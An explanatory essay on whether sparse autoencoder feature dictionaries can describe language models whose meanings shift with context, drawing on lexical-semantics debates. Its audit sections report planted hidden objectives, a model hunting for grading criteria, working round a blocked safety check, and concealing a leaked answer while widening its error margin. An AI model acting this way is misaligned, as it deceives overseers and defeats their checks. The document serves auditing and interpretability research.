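# Can a fixed dictionary of concepts describe a language model whose meanings shift with context?

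## Background: what a dictionary of features is and what can shift with context

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes a long list of numbers for each token and revises it in a series of steps called layers. The list for one position in the text at one layer is an *activation*. People can't read activations directly, so interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such models, try to rewrite each one as a combination of *features* from a fixed *dictionary*. Each feature has a short label, such as "Arabic script". A small second network, called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), learns the dictionary. Auditors, who examine models for undesirable goals or behaviour, use the labels as evidence, which only works if a label that fits a feature in one text also fits it in the next.

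### Why directions and not neurons

Neurons, each a single number in the activation, make poor units to label in practice, though they are the obvious choice. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*.

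"Polysemantic" is easy to confuse with "polysemous", which linguists use for a word with several related meanings, like "space". In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) use "polysemantic" for activity inside a model and "polysemous" for words. For example, a neuron that responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text is polysemantic, but those are not two senses of one word. The researchers suspect, however, that polysemous words may be one natural source of polysemantic activity.

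The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, and that the overlap does little harm because only a few features are present at any moment. If this is right, finding a feature means finding a direction, which is a fixed set of proportions across all the numbers in the activation.

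Earlier work on word meaning used a similar idea. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied older systems that give each word one vector (a list of numbers) regardless of the sentence it appears in. They argued that the vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for the garment, the drawn match and the physical act, and they recovered approximate senses using about 2,000 shared directions. A language model instead computes a new activation at each position from the text so far, so "tie" has one activation in a match report and another in a shop catalogue.

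### The formula and the training objective

An SAE rewrites an activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_M(x)·d_M

Each d is a direction of length 1, b is a constant offset, and each f(x) is a strength, either zero or positive. After training, the directions stay the same for every text and only the strengths vary. To get the strengths, the SAE's *encoder* takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x for each feature, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. The *decoder* then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to b.

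M is much larger than the dimension of x. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to a million entries, of which about 10 to 150 are meant to be active at a given position. They call the entries "latents" instead of the more common "features" because what an SAE learns may not match the concepts the model represents.

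Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following quantity small, averaged over a great many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x))

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x, so the left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which is the total strength of the active features multiplied by λ. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that this penalty also shrinks the strengths of the features that remain active. McDougall and colleagues instead penalise the number of active features.

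Neither term mentions meaning, and neither mentions what the model goes on to do with the activation. The standard SAE learns to copy activations using few ingredients, and that's all. (McDougall and colleagues fine-tune a select few of theirs to preserve the model's predictions as well.)

### A worked example

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the dictionary held three directions: (1, 0) with the label "France", (0, 1) with the label "cooking", and (0.6, 0.8) with the label "French cuisine". The activation (3, 4) is exactly three units of "France" plus four units of "cooking". It is also exactly five units of "French cuisine", because 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. Infinitely many blends of these two descriptions also work, such as 2.5 units of "French cuisine" with 1.5 of "France" and 2 of "cooking".

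All three descriptions have zero reconstruction error, so the choice between them depends on the penalty. The total strength is 7 for "France" plus "cooking", 6 for the blend and 5 for "French cuisine" alone, so a penalty on total strength favors "French cuisine". A penalty on the number of active features does too, because "French cuisine" is one feature and the alternatives use two or three. If "French cuisine" is deleted from the list, the same activation is described as "France" plus "cooking", although nothing in the model has changed. Arora and colleagues had the same difficulty with "tie", whose vector can be split into senses in infinitely many ways. They avoided it by requiring many words to share the same small set of directions.

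The size of the penalty also affects which features are active. Take the activation (4, 4) and a penalty of λ for each active feature. Five units of "French cuisine" and one of "France" reproduce the activation exactly, with a total penalty of 2λ. "French cuisine" alone, at its best strength of 5.6, gives (3.36, 4.48), with a squared error of 0.64 and a penalty of λ. The sum, 0.64 + λ, is less than 2λ when λ exceeds 0.64, so the description then omits "France".

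In real training, the SAE learns the directions along with the strengths, so a badly chosen penalty can make the dictionary itself wrong. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) demonstrates this on artificial data with known features, about 11 of them active at a time. An SAE with 11 active entries recovered the features exactly. With only 5, the SAE blended features that tend to occur together, which affected every entry in the dictionary. With 18, it again blended some features, but many entries were still correct. The true features of a real language model are unknown, which is why Lamsiyah and colleagues treat good reconstruction and recovery of the right features as separate achievements.

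### The 2023 origin of the method

SAEs became a standard tool for language models after Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied one to a deliberately tiny model with a single layer and 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations and studied one dictionary of 4,096 in detail. One of its features was active mostly on Arabic script, which made up 81% of the tokens that activated it but only 0.13% of the training tokens. Removing that feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic. One of the researchers also scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. This researcher had a confident, specific hypothesis about the median feature but none about the median neuron. Other groups were working on the same idea at the time.

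The paper takes no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. It also notes a limit of testing on a one-layer model. In such a model, a feature's effect on the output is nearly linear, meaning that it raises the scores of roughly the same tokens whatever else is active, but this is not guaranteed in deeper models.

### How a feature gets its label

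Training produces directions but no names for them. Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude describe features from examples of tokens on which they were active. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the procedure. In outline, they run the model over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. They show a second language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, and ask it for a short description. To test the description, they give a language model only that description and have it distinguish new excerpts that activate the feature from excerpts that don't. Describing a million features this way costs about $200.

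The choice of excerpts affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that using the excerpts with the strongest activations often produces specific labels that miss much of what else activates the feature, while sampling evenly across all activation strengths can produce labels too broad to be useful.

Some feature labels are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs". Text written to fit that label failed to activate the feature, and the real trigger turned out to be the word "Hates" in film titles. Other features lack evidence that a reader could check. *Follow the Features* (2026) reports what Neuronpedia, a public database of features, lists for the four features that mattered most to its method for choosing training data. Three had no stored activations. The fourth had a label and examples, but the examples were mostly spaces before numbers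 and the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which did not obviously fit the label. These few cases don't establish how often labels fail, but they support Lamsiyah and colleagues' view that a description is a hypothesis about the feature. They grade the support for a label as weak if it rests on selected examples, moderate if the label predicts activity on unseen text, and strong only if it has been tested on near misses and counterexamples.

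### Three things that pass for a feature's meaning

A feature's meaning can be the inputs that activate it, its label, or its effect on the model's output. The label usually summarizes the inputs, and readers then take it as a guide to the effect.

The inputs that activate a feature can differ greatly from its effect on the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it moves the model's output towards war, so the feature seems to promote the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A label based only on the inputs would be accurate but would miss this effect. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation,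 but the inputs that activate it have no simple description.

What activates a feature can differ from what the feature does because the two depend on different numbers. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as having two parts. The encoder's weights determine which activations switch it on, and the decoder's direction is what it adds once it is on. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also measured the gap. They gave a judge model a label and three sets of generated text, only one of which came from amplifying the labeled feature, and asked which set matched. Labels based on outputs generally did better on this test, while labels based on inputs did better at predicting what activates a feature. The differences were up to 15 to 30 percentage points in each direction. Combining both kinds of evidence generally worked best.

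### Three kinds of context shift

In a *change of entry*, the same word activates different features in different contexts. Minegishi and colleagues compare "space" in a sentence about astronauts with "space" in one about the gap between someone's teeth. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the most active feature in the astronaut sentence favoured output words such as "flight" and "gravity", while the most active feature in the teeth sentence favoured words such as "Layout" and "vacated". A fixed list can easily handle this kind of shift because it contains both features, and the activation already carries information from the surrounding text that can activate the right one.

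Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation, whereas sparse autoencoder (SAE) training treats each position as independent of the others. In their example, "The old man the boat", "man" is the verb. When they grouped the words by their SAE features, the grouping followed the misleading reading, in which "the old man" is a noun phrase. Their own method, which separates out what the earlier text predicts, recovered the correct reading.

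In a *change of effect*, the same feature is active but has different consequences. Removing a feature subtracts its direction, multiplied by its strength, from the activation. The effect depends on the later layers, which also respond to everything else in the activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two kinds of feature. A feature for Paris might be expected to push the output in a similar direction whether the prompt is about capitals or holidays. A feature that supports copying an earlier word will favour "enlarged" when that is the word to copy, and a different word in another prompt. This is a problem for a fixed dictionary because an auditor can't tell from the label "copying", even if it is accurate, which output the feature will promote.

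In a *change of what a direction tracks*, the direction stays the same but comes to indicate something else. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from activations, to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions. They then told the model that it was opposite day and gave it a couple of examples of reversed answers. On new science questions, the false answers now scored higher on the "factual" direction than the true ones. Lampinen and colleagues consider it plausible that the direction had never tracked truth, only whichever answer was the right one to give, which was the true answer until opposite day. In either case, the label "factual" would mislead an auditor, and adding entries to the dictionary would not correct it. They think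 the result is a problem for SAEs too, since SAEs rely on a direction having the same meaning throughout a context. Their direction came from a probe, though, so applying the result to SAE dictionary entries is an inference.

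## How audits use fixed lists of features

An auditor using a dictionary usually runs the model on some prompts, ranks the features by how active they are at each token, filters out the ones that look uninformative and reads the labels of the rest. The auditor uses the labels to form a hypothesis, for example that the model is biased about AI regulation. They then test it by questioning the model, or by removing a feature (*ablation*) or amplifying it (*steering*) to see whether the output changes.

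### An automated audit, step by step

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such tools help an auditor find known faults in a model. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with downloadable weights. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Each behaviour has four versions because the researchers combined two methods of training it in with two methods of training the model not to admit to it.

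The auditor is also a language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the target model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if another model judges any of the ten guesses correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

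The SAE tool works as follows:

1. It runs the target on 50 fixed, general-purpose investigation prompts and records the activations at layer 50.
2. It computes the 50 most active features at each token, using a dictionary and labels that the company Goodfire made for the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 discards features that are low-level or syntactic.
4. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores how well the features at each token fit a common theme, and the tool drops every token that scores below 0.4.
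5. The auditor gets the labels that remain.

The auditor can't choose the prompts, so it can't see which features its own questions would activate. Some of the hidden behaviours appear only in particular settings, such as inserting messages about AI welfare when the model treats its task as generating synthetic data. If none of the 50 prompts creates that setting, the relevant features may never become active.

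The theme filter could also remove evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues regard tokens with no common theme as probably noise. They chose a threshold of 0.4 because lower ones let in too much noise and higher ones dropped too many useful tokens. But a token with one revealing feature active among many unrelated ones will also score low. The labels come from the ordinary Llama, and Sheshadri and colleagues report no check that the labels still fit after the extra training.

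### How the SAE tool compared

With chat alone, the auditor found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It has a second model write many varied text openings, which the target continues outside the usual chat format. The next two tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also generated varied prompts. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target.

Some other tools that use the model's internals did better, but only on some targets. On models trained on documents describing their behaviour, with the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. With the stronger training, they averaged three to four percentage points worse than chat alone.

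SAE features did help in one case. Some of the models express scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On one of these models, the auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE tool. Features about AI governance and criticism of government led the auditor to question the model about AI policy until the bias appeared. However, with each of three other tools, the auditor found the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs.

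In another case, the auditor failed even though the features were relevant. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE tool showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the hidden behaviour. The auditor then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and never tested for the cheating.

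The low success rate isn't good evidence that the labels were wrong, because it also depends on the prompts, the filters and the skill of one fairly small auditing model. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable auditors may make better use of the same tools. They also warn that behaviours trained into a model this narrowly may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely.

Human auditors have also used SAE features to find a planted fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who hadn't been told the objective then looked for it, and three found it. The successful teams used SAE features, behavioural tests and searches of the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the features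 contributed.

### Features in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has used SAE features to examine its own models before release, and reports the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) includes a case where features gave a useful lead that needed correcting. A software tool returned 492 for a maths problem instead of the correct answer, 491, and the model then reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model had intended to deceive.

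The researchers traced which features contributed to the answer and found a more innocent explanation. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and this earlier result outweighed the tool's output. Deception features did become active just after the model gave the corrected number, and Anthropic concluded that the model had recognised by then that its report was misleading. The features were worth following up, but the researchers couldn't tell from the labels alone whether the deception came before or after the answer.

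Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes how the company monitored features on a much larger scale. The researchers listed concepts that worried them, including deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested, and used pairs of contrasting texts to find a feature for each. They then sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged any in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a comparison set. A Claude-based system grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing a story in which a character invokes it. People reviewed the most concerning of the remaining groups.

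That removal step is necessary because the same label can be accurate in both harmless and worrying contexts. A "deception" feature could be active both when the model deceives someone and when it summarizes a spy novel. The list of features is fixed across contexts, so auditors have to use the surrounding text to tell these cases apart.

The monitoring did find notable behaviour. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched its file system for the criteria for grading its work, which it eventually found. In another, the model was supposed to delete some files but had no tool for doing so, because of a bug in the training scenario, so it emptied them instead. A "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" feature was active as it considered doing this. Anthropic took this to mean that the model represented the workaround as morally wrong, and worried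 that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions. The transcript shows that the model emptied the files, but Anthropic's conclusion about guilt depends heavily on the label given to one active feature.

Anthropic was more cautious about another episode, in which a safety check blocked the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script and the model planned a way round the check. Features related to evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, though the text the model was writing mentioned none of these. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked getting round a check but didn't show that the model considered this wrong. A separate tool's free-text descriptions of the activations suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate.

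Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, reports no SAE features in its section on the model's internals. It instead uses natural language autoencoders, which generate a free-text description of each activation rather than choosing from a list. Anthropic had already taken this approach for Claude Opus 5, whose *System Card* (2026) came out on July 24. The September section gives no reason for the change, so it isn't evidence that features had failed.

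### One labeled list for many models

The audits above each used a dictionary made for one model or an earlier version of it. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose reusing one list of 65,536 entries, which they call an atlas, for every new model. An auditor trains the atlas on a panel of reference models, labels it once, and then connects each new model to it.

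To test this on models that an atlas had never seen, Wu and Che trained two atlases from a pool of five open models. One left out Mistral and the other left out Qwen, so each had a panel of four. For a text x, an atlas has the form

z(x) = E(h₁(x), h₂(x), h₃(x), h₄(x))

hᵢ(x) ≈ Dᵢ z(x)

Here h₁ to h₄ are the activations of the four panel models, and E is one encoder that takes all four as input. Its output z(x) is a list of 65,536 strengths, most of them zero. Each panel model has its own decoder Dᵢ, which holds one direction per entry. To connect a new model, the auditor keeps everything else frozen and fits only a new decoder:

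h_new(x) ≈ D_new z(x)

The new model's activations don't appear in z(x), so whether an entry is active on a text depends only on the reference models. If an auditor compares two versions of Mistral, one ordinary and one with a hidden objective, both get the same active entries at the same strengths on the same text. The two versions can have different directions in D_new, but each version's directions are the same for every text. If the audited model treats one kind of request unusually, the list of active entries won't change to reflect it.

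Wu and Che therefore don't count an active entry alone as evidence about the new model. They also require that the entry has a strong direction in the new decoder, that it corresponds to a difference in behaviour, or that intervening on it has an effect. They measure a direction's strength by the logarithm of its length relative to the model's median. One entry, labelled as phishing, tracking and other deceptive or harmful requests, scores 0.49 for Mistral, while the panel models range from 0.13 to 0.74. An auditor can tell from this that Mistral uses the entry fairly typically overall, but not how Mistral uses it in a given conversation.

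Intervention gave better evidence that some entries carry over to new models. Wu and Che found the ten entries most closely tied to refusing harmful requests and amplified them in two models that had not been used to build the relevant atlas. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen, and neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests. The shared list worked in this test, but refusal is only one behaviour, and the result doesn't show that the labels on the other entries carry over.

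The atlas also misses a lot. Wu and Che measure this by the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the model's average activation. Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than guessing the average. The panel models scored between 0.31 and 0.53. Mistral scored 0.59 when left out of the panel, and Qwen 0.73, so by this measure the list leaves out more than half of what varies in either model's activations. (Wu and Che also give a figure of only 0.117 for a Mistral with a planted objective, and don't account for the difference.)

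Some of the missing variance may not matter much. When Wu and Che replaced Mistral's activations with the atlas's reconstructions, the model's next-token predictions changed by a KL divergence of 0.43, where zero means no change. This is within the panel's range of 0.17 to 0.44. Qwen's predictions changed by 1.25, about seven times as much as when Qwen was on the panel. But a rare, harmful behaviour could depend on information that has little effect on average predictions, so even Mistral's result doesn't establish that the atlas covers what an auditor is looking for.

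For the part the atlas misses, there is a second channel. Wu and Che subtract the atlas's reconstruction from the new model's activation, which leaves a residual:

r(x) = h_new(x) − D_new z(x)

They then train a new, smaller SAE on the residuals. Its entries are specific to that audit and need labels of their own.

Wu and Che tested this residual channel by training versions of Mistral and Qwen to pursue planted objectives: promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion, or inserting advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They collected transcripts in which the model pursued its objective and matched transcripts in which it didn't, trained a residual SAE on both, and ranked its entries by how much more active they were in the first set. An entry for the planted objective ranked first in every run. On Mistral, the best matching entry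 ranked on average 12th in an ordinary SAE trained on the modified model and 9th in a dictionary trained jointly on that model and Llama.

Subtracting the top six directions while the model wrote its answers reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of test prompts to none. The behaviour didn't appear on the control prompts with or without the subtraction. Wu and Che note that subtracting directions can make the answers generic, and they treat it as a way to diagnose the behaviour, not to fix it.

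This is evidence that the residual contains the planted objectives, but it's weaker evidence for a fixed inventory. The entries that identified the objectives came from a new dictionary, not from the 65,536 labeled entries. The method also needed transcripts that already displayed the objective, and an auditor could probably have noticed the mousse by reading them. The comparison with other dictionaries is also confounded by training data, because the residual SAE was trained on the audit transcripts while the others were trained on 400 million tokens.

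Wu and Che also examined the residual channel in cases where nobody had planted anything. In Qwen, it contained a group of features about emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments. Suppressing these features reduced the share of answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42% on the test prompts and left answers on unrelated topics, such as mathematics and recipes, essentially unchanged. Wu and Che stress that this result describes Qwen only relative to the four other models. A panel with models more like Qwen might have put the same features in the atlas, and they would not have stood out.

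### Leads and assurance

In most of these results, an active feature gives the auditor a lead to investigate. If the feature's label is wrong, the auditor wastes time on something innocent. But an auditor can also use a dictionary for assurance, arguing that the model did nothing wrong because no feature for wrongdoing was active. If the dictionary is wrong in that case, the auditor misses a fault, and nobody has a reason to keep looking.

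Anthropic made a small inference of this second kind about an early version of Mythos Preview. The researchers had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model then submitted the answer without disclosing the leak, and widened its stated margin of error to look less suspicious. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic took to suggest that the search was "genuinely accidental". Features associated with cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared.

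Such features can provide very useful leads when they are active and still give almost no assurance when they are inactive. How much assurance they give depends on how often they are active when a model breaks a rule on purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they are active in 30% of deliberate violations and 5% of accidental ones. Finding them active multiplies the odds that a violation was deliberate by 0.30/0.05 = 6. Finding them inactive multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, so even odds become roughly three to four. For an inactive result to cut the odds to about a tenth of their earlier value, the features would have to be active in 90% of deliberate violations.

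Anthropic gives no such rate with its inference. The later activity does show that the dictionary has features for cheating that can become active in this sort of task. But they became active when the model already had the answer in its context, and deliberately writing a broad search might involve different features.

An audit can give assurance about a fault only if the dictionary has an entry for it and the auditor looks at that entry. Anthropic's monitoring started from a list of concepts, with additions from transcripts that the researchers had studied, so the monitoring would not flag a fault outside that list. The atlas has a further gap because, as Wu and Che point out, a mechanism that every panel model shares will look normal. If all four reference models flatter their users, the atlas can represent flattery and still not flag it as unusual in a fifth model that does the same.

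An entry must also stand for the same thing in the audited model as in the model where someone labeled it. Anthropic trained its Opus 4.6 dictionary on one version of the model from partway through training and used it on others, after checking that the reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed about the same. This is a sensible check on the dictionary as a whole, but it could miss a change in one important feature, because both figures can stay the same while that feature becomes active on different texts.

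Finally, the labels have to be valid in the contexts being audited. A label based on short excerpts of ordinary text may not fit a long coding session in which the model runs commands and reads files. If a feature activates for the wrong reason, a reviewer can find the error by reading the transcript, as Anthropic's pipeline does with fiction. But reviewers will miss cases where the context keeps a feature from activating when it should, because the monitor does not flag those transcripts.

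## First view: list every meaning, and let context choose among the entries

If a dictionary had an entry for every meaning a model represents, and each entry meant the same thing wherever it was active, context would only determine which entries are active. An auditor could then check each label once and rely on it from then on. Many linguists have described words in a similar way, and the debate over word meanings is older than the one over features.

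### The sense enumeration lexicon

A *sense enumeration lexicon* stores each meaning of a word as a separate entry. "Bank" has one entry for the side of a river and another for a business that holds money, and the rest of the sentence determines which one applies. Pustejovsky (1995), who opposes this approach, says theoretical and computational linguists have largely treated vocabulary this way.

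The best-known example is WordNet, a database of English built at Princeton. Lascarides, in *FNLP Lecture 20b*, counts 155,000 distinct words and phrases in it and 207,000 word-meaning pairs. Nouns have 1.24 senses on average and verbs 2.17. Among words with more than one sense, the averages are 2.79 and 3.57. Together, these averages imply that only about 13% of nouns and 46% of verbs have multiple senses for context to choose among.

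Such a list is finite, so people can read and correct it. It also makes annotation simple. Lexicographers at Princeton labeled every noun, verb, adjective and adverb in a set of texts with its WordNet sense, and other researchers could then score a program by how often it chose the same sense. An auditor would like features to work this way, each with a numbered entry, a definition and a test of whether the entry applies.

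Psychological experiments also give some evidence that people select among stored meanings. For a second or two after hearing "bank" on its own, people are quicker to recognise both "river" and "money" as words. In a sentence that suits only one meaning, the advantage for the other word disappears within 50 to 200 milliseconds. But the pattern doesn't hold for every word. In an experiment by Williams, hearing "firm" where it meant "strict" still made "solid" easier to recognise, but hearing it where it meant "solid" didn't do the same for "strict". The two senses don't seem to be independent entries.

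One complaint about lists is that they are incomplete. WordNet lacks "hoodie" and "take a break", and Lascarides also mentions uses that are new but predictable, as in "Badger is a delicacy in Mongolia", where the animal's name stands for its meat. Pustejovsky and others would generate such senses by rule as they come up in sentences. Nirenburg and Raskin (2001), in *Choices for Lexical Semantics*, reply that the compilers of a list can apply the same rules in advance, so the list covers exactly the same senses and the only difference is when the rules run. They also found that rules speed up compiling. An expert writes one or two entries an hour from scratch, while a beginner applying a rule can produce up to 30. A use that no existing rule predicts is a problem for both approaches.

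This seems to me a good answer on coverage, but it assumes that there is a fact about which senses a word has.

### Kilgarriff's objection

In *I don't believe in word senses* (2008, first published in 1997), the computational linguist Adam Kilgarriff argues that word senses "exist only relative to a task".

Linguists have tests for counting senses. "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes" can't mean that one brought a fish and the other a weapon, so "pike" has two senses. "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick" is fine if one raised his left hand and the other his right, so "hand" is merely unspecific. It is less clear whether "Ellen bought some beans, and so did Harry" works if Ellen bought plants and Harry bought food. Kilgarriff chose "beans" because dictionaries had disagreed about it, and the test doesn't settle the disagreement, though it does work on words like "pike" whose senses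 were already clear.

Context also does more than select an entry. The relevant part of the bike is its mechanism in "He doesn't often oil his bike" and its frame and saddle in "Madeleine dried off her bike", but few people would want separate entries for "bike" to cover this difference.

Kilgarriff looked at what lexicographers do. They collect examples of a word in use, sort them into clusters, work out what the examples in each cluster have in common, and write a definition of what they share. A cluster gets into the dictionary if it is common enough and readers couldn't predict it from the other senses. How common it must be depends on the dictionary's audience and length.

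The British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, has 715 examples of "handbag", and in about 97% of them the word means an ordinary bag. In a few, a handbag is a comic weapon ("handbags at 10 paces"), and in others "handbag" is a kind of dance music from around 1990. A general dictionary is right to leave out the music sense, though a dictionary for music journalists of the 1990s would be right to include it. In a companion paper, *What is word sense disambiguation good for?*, Kilgarriff expects people who build a lexicon for one application to include only the distinctions that application uses.

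Kilgarriff rejects the idea of one correct list that serves every purpose, but he doesn't reject lists themselves. When a language-processing system misreads an unfamiliar use, he recommends adding an entry for it instead of trying to compute the new meaning.

Kilgarriff was writing about words, but a similar objection applies to features. Whoever trains an SAE chooses how many entries it has and how many can be active at once, and these choices affect whether two similar things share an entry. An auditor might want twenty entries for kinds of deception and one for cheese, but the standard training objective doesn't favour that list over one with the numbers reversed.

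### Whether features separate the senses of a word

Minegishi and colleagues tested whether SAE features behave like listed senses. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, half with the same meaning and half with different meanings, and checked whether the word's most active feature was the same in both sentences. In GPT-2 small, larger dictionaries generally did better, though the gains levelled off. Features separated different meanings more often in deeper layers, which fits the idea that the model resolves a word's meaning gradually across layers. Two newer kinds of SAE, designed to reconstruct activations better with fewer active features, did worse overall than the plain kind.

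The answer key in this test is open to Kilgarriff's objection because it treats "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth" as the same meaning. A dictionary with separate features for clearings and gaps would lose a mark on this pair, although it would be the better dictionary for some purposes.

The way an SAE is trained also affects whether different meanings get separate entries. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a feature from Google's Gemma 2 9B that covered both baked cookies and browser cookies. Adding a training penalty on features that can be decomposed into others produced a separate entry for each meaning. The same method separated the "too" in "too hot" from the "too" in "me too", and a sudden flash from Adobe Flash.

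One could conclude that the ordinary method had wrongly merged two things that are separate in the model. One could also conclude, with Kilgarriff, that the number of entries depends on the method and that neither number is right. Examples like these can't show which conclusion is correct. To choose between them, we would need an independent reason to think a model has one correct list.

### The atomic theory

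Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, published in October, offer such a reason. Their starting assumption, which they call a postulate, is that a model's representation of any text x has the form

f(x) = A z(x)

Here f(x) is the vector the model computes. A is a matrix whose M columns are fixed directions, and z(x) is a list of M strengths, each zero or positive. This is the earlier SAE formula without the offset, and it is exact instead of approximate, so context can again change only the strengths.

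The postulate has two further conditions:

- **Sparsity.** At most K of the strengths in z(x) are above zero for any text. Peng and colleagues call K the description length.
- **Well-behaved directions.** No combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. It follows that two different descriptions of at most K entries can't give the same vector, because subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2K directions that cancels exactly.

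The three-entry dictionary of "France", "cooking" and "French cuisine" fails the second condition if K is 2, because 0.6 times "France" plus 0.8 times "cooking" minus "French cuisine" is zero. This is why the same activation had several descriptions.

The uniqueness theorem also requires *richness*, which means that every combination of K features must occur, in freely varying proportions. More precisely, for every set of K features, there must be inputs that use only features from that set, with strengths so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all.

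Now take any rival dictionary that also has well-behaved directions and reproduces f(x) exactly for every x. If z is rich, the rival must be the same dictionary with its entries in a different order, provided at least one of these holds:

- it has the same number of entries and the same description length;
- it has a shorter description length;
- it has fewer entries and a description length below 2K.

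So the theorem allows a smaller dictionary if it needs at least 2K entries for some input, one of the same size if it sometimes needs more than K, and a larger one if it sometimes needs K or more. If a model had 131,072 true features and used at most 128 at a time, a dictionary with even one fewer entry would need at least 256 for some text.

The hard part of the proof is showing that a smaller dictionary can't keep descriptions below 2K. Peng and colleagues link each true direction to the rival directions needed to build it. They then show that if descriptions stay below 2K, every group of true directions is linked to at least as many rival directions as it has members. By Hall's theorem, each true direction can then be paired with a different rival direction, so the rival dictionary can't be smaller. They also checked the results in the proof assistant Lean.

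If the postulate is true of a model, this is a strong reply to Kilgarriff, because there is a best list that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. But that is a large assumption. Real SAEs leave reconstruction error, and when K is 2 or more, richness requires infinitely many inputs for every combination of features, including combinations nobody would ever write about. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's strength could be a reason to doubt the postulate.

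### Sidewalks, trees and the recovery principle

Nobody knows the true number of features, and any SAE is probably too small to hold them all. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the *recovery principle*, covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right. Under certain conditions, such a dictionary still contains the true features that are most common in its training data, and a larger dictionary contains more of the true features.

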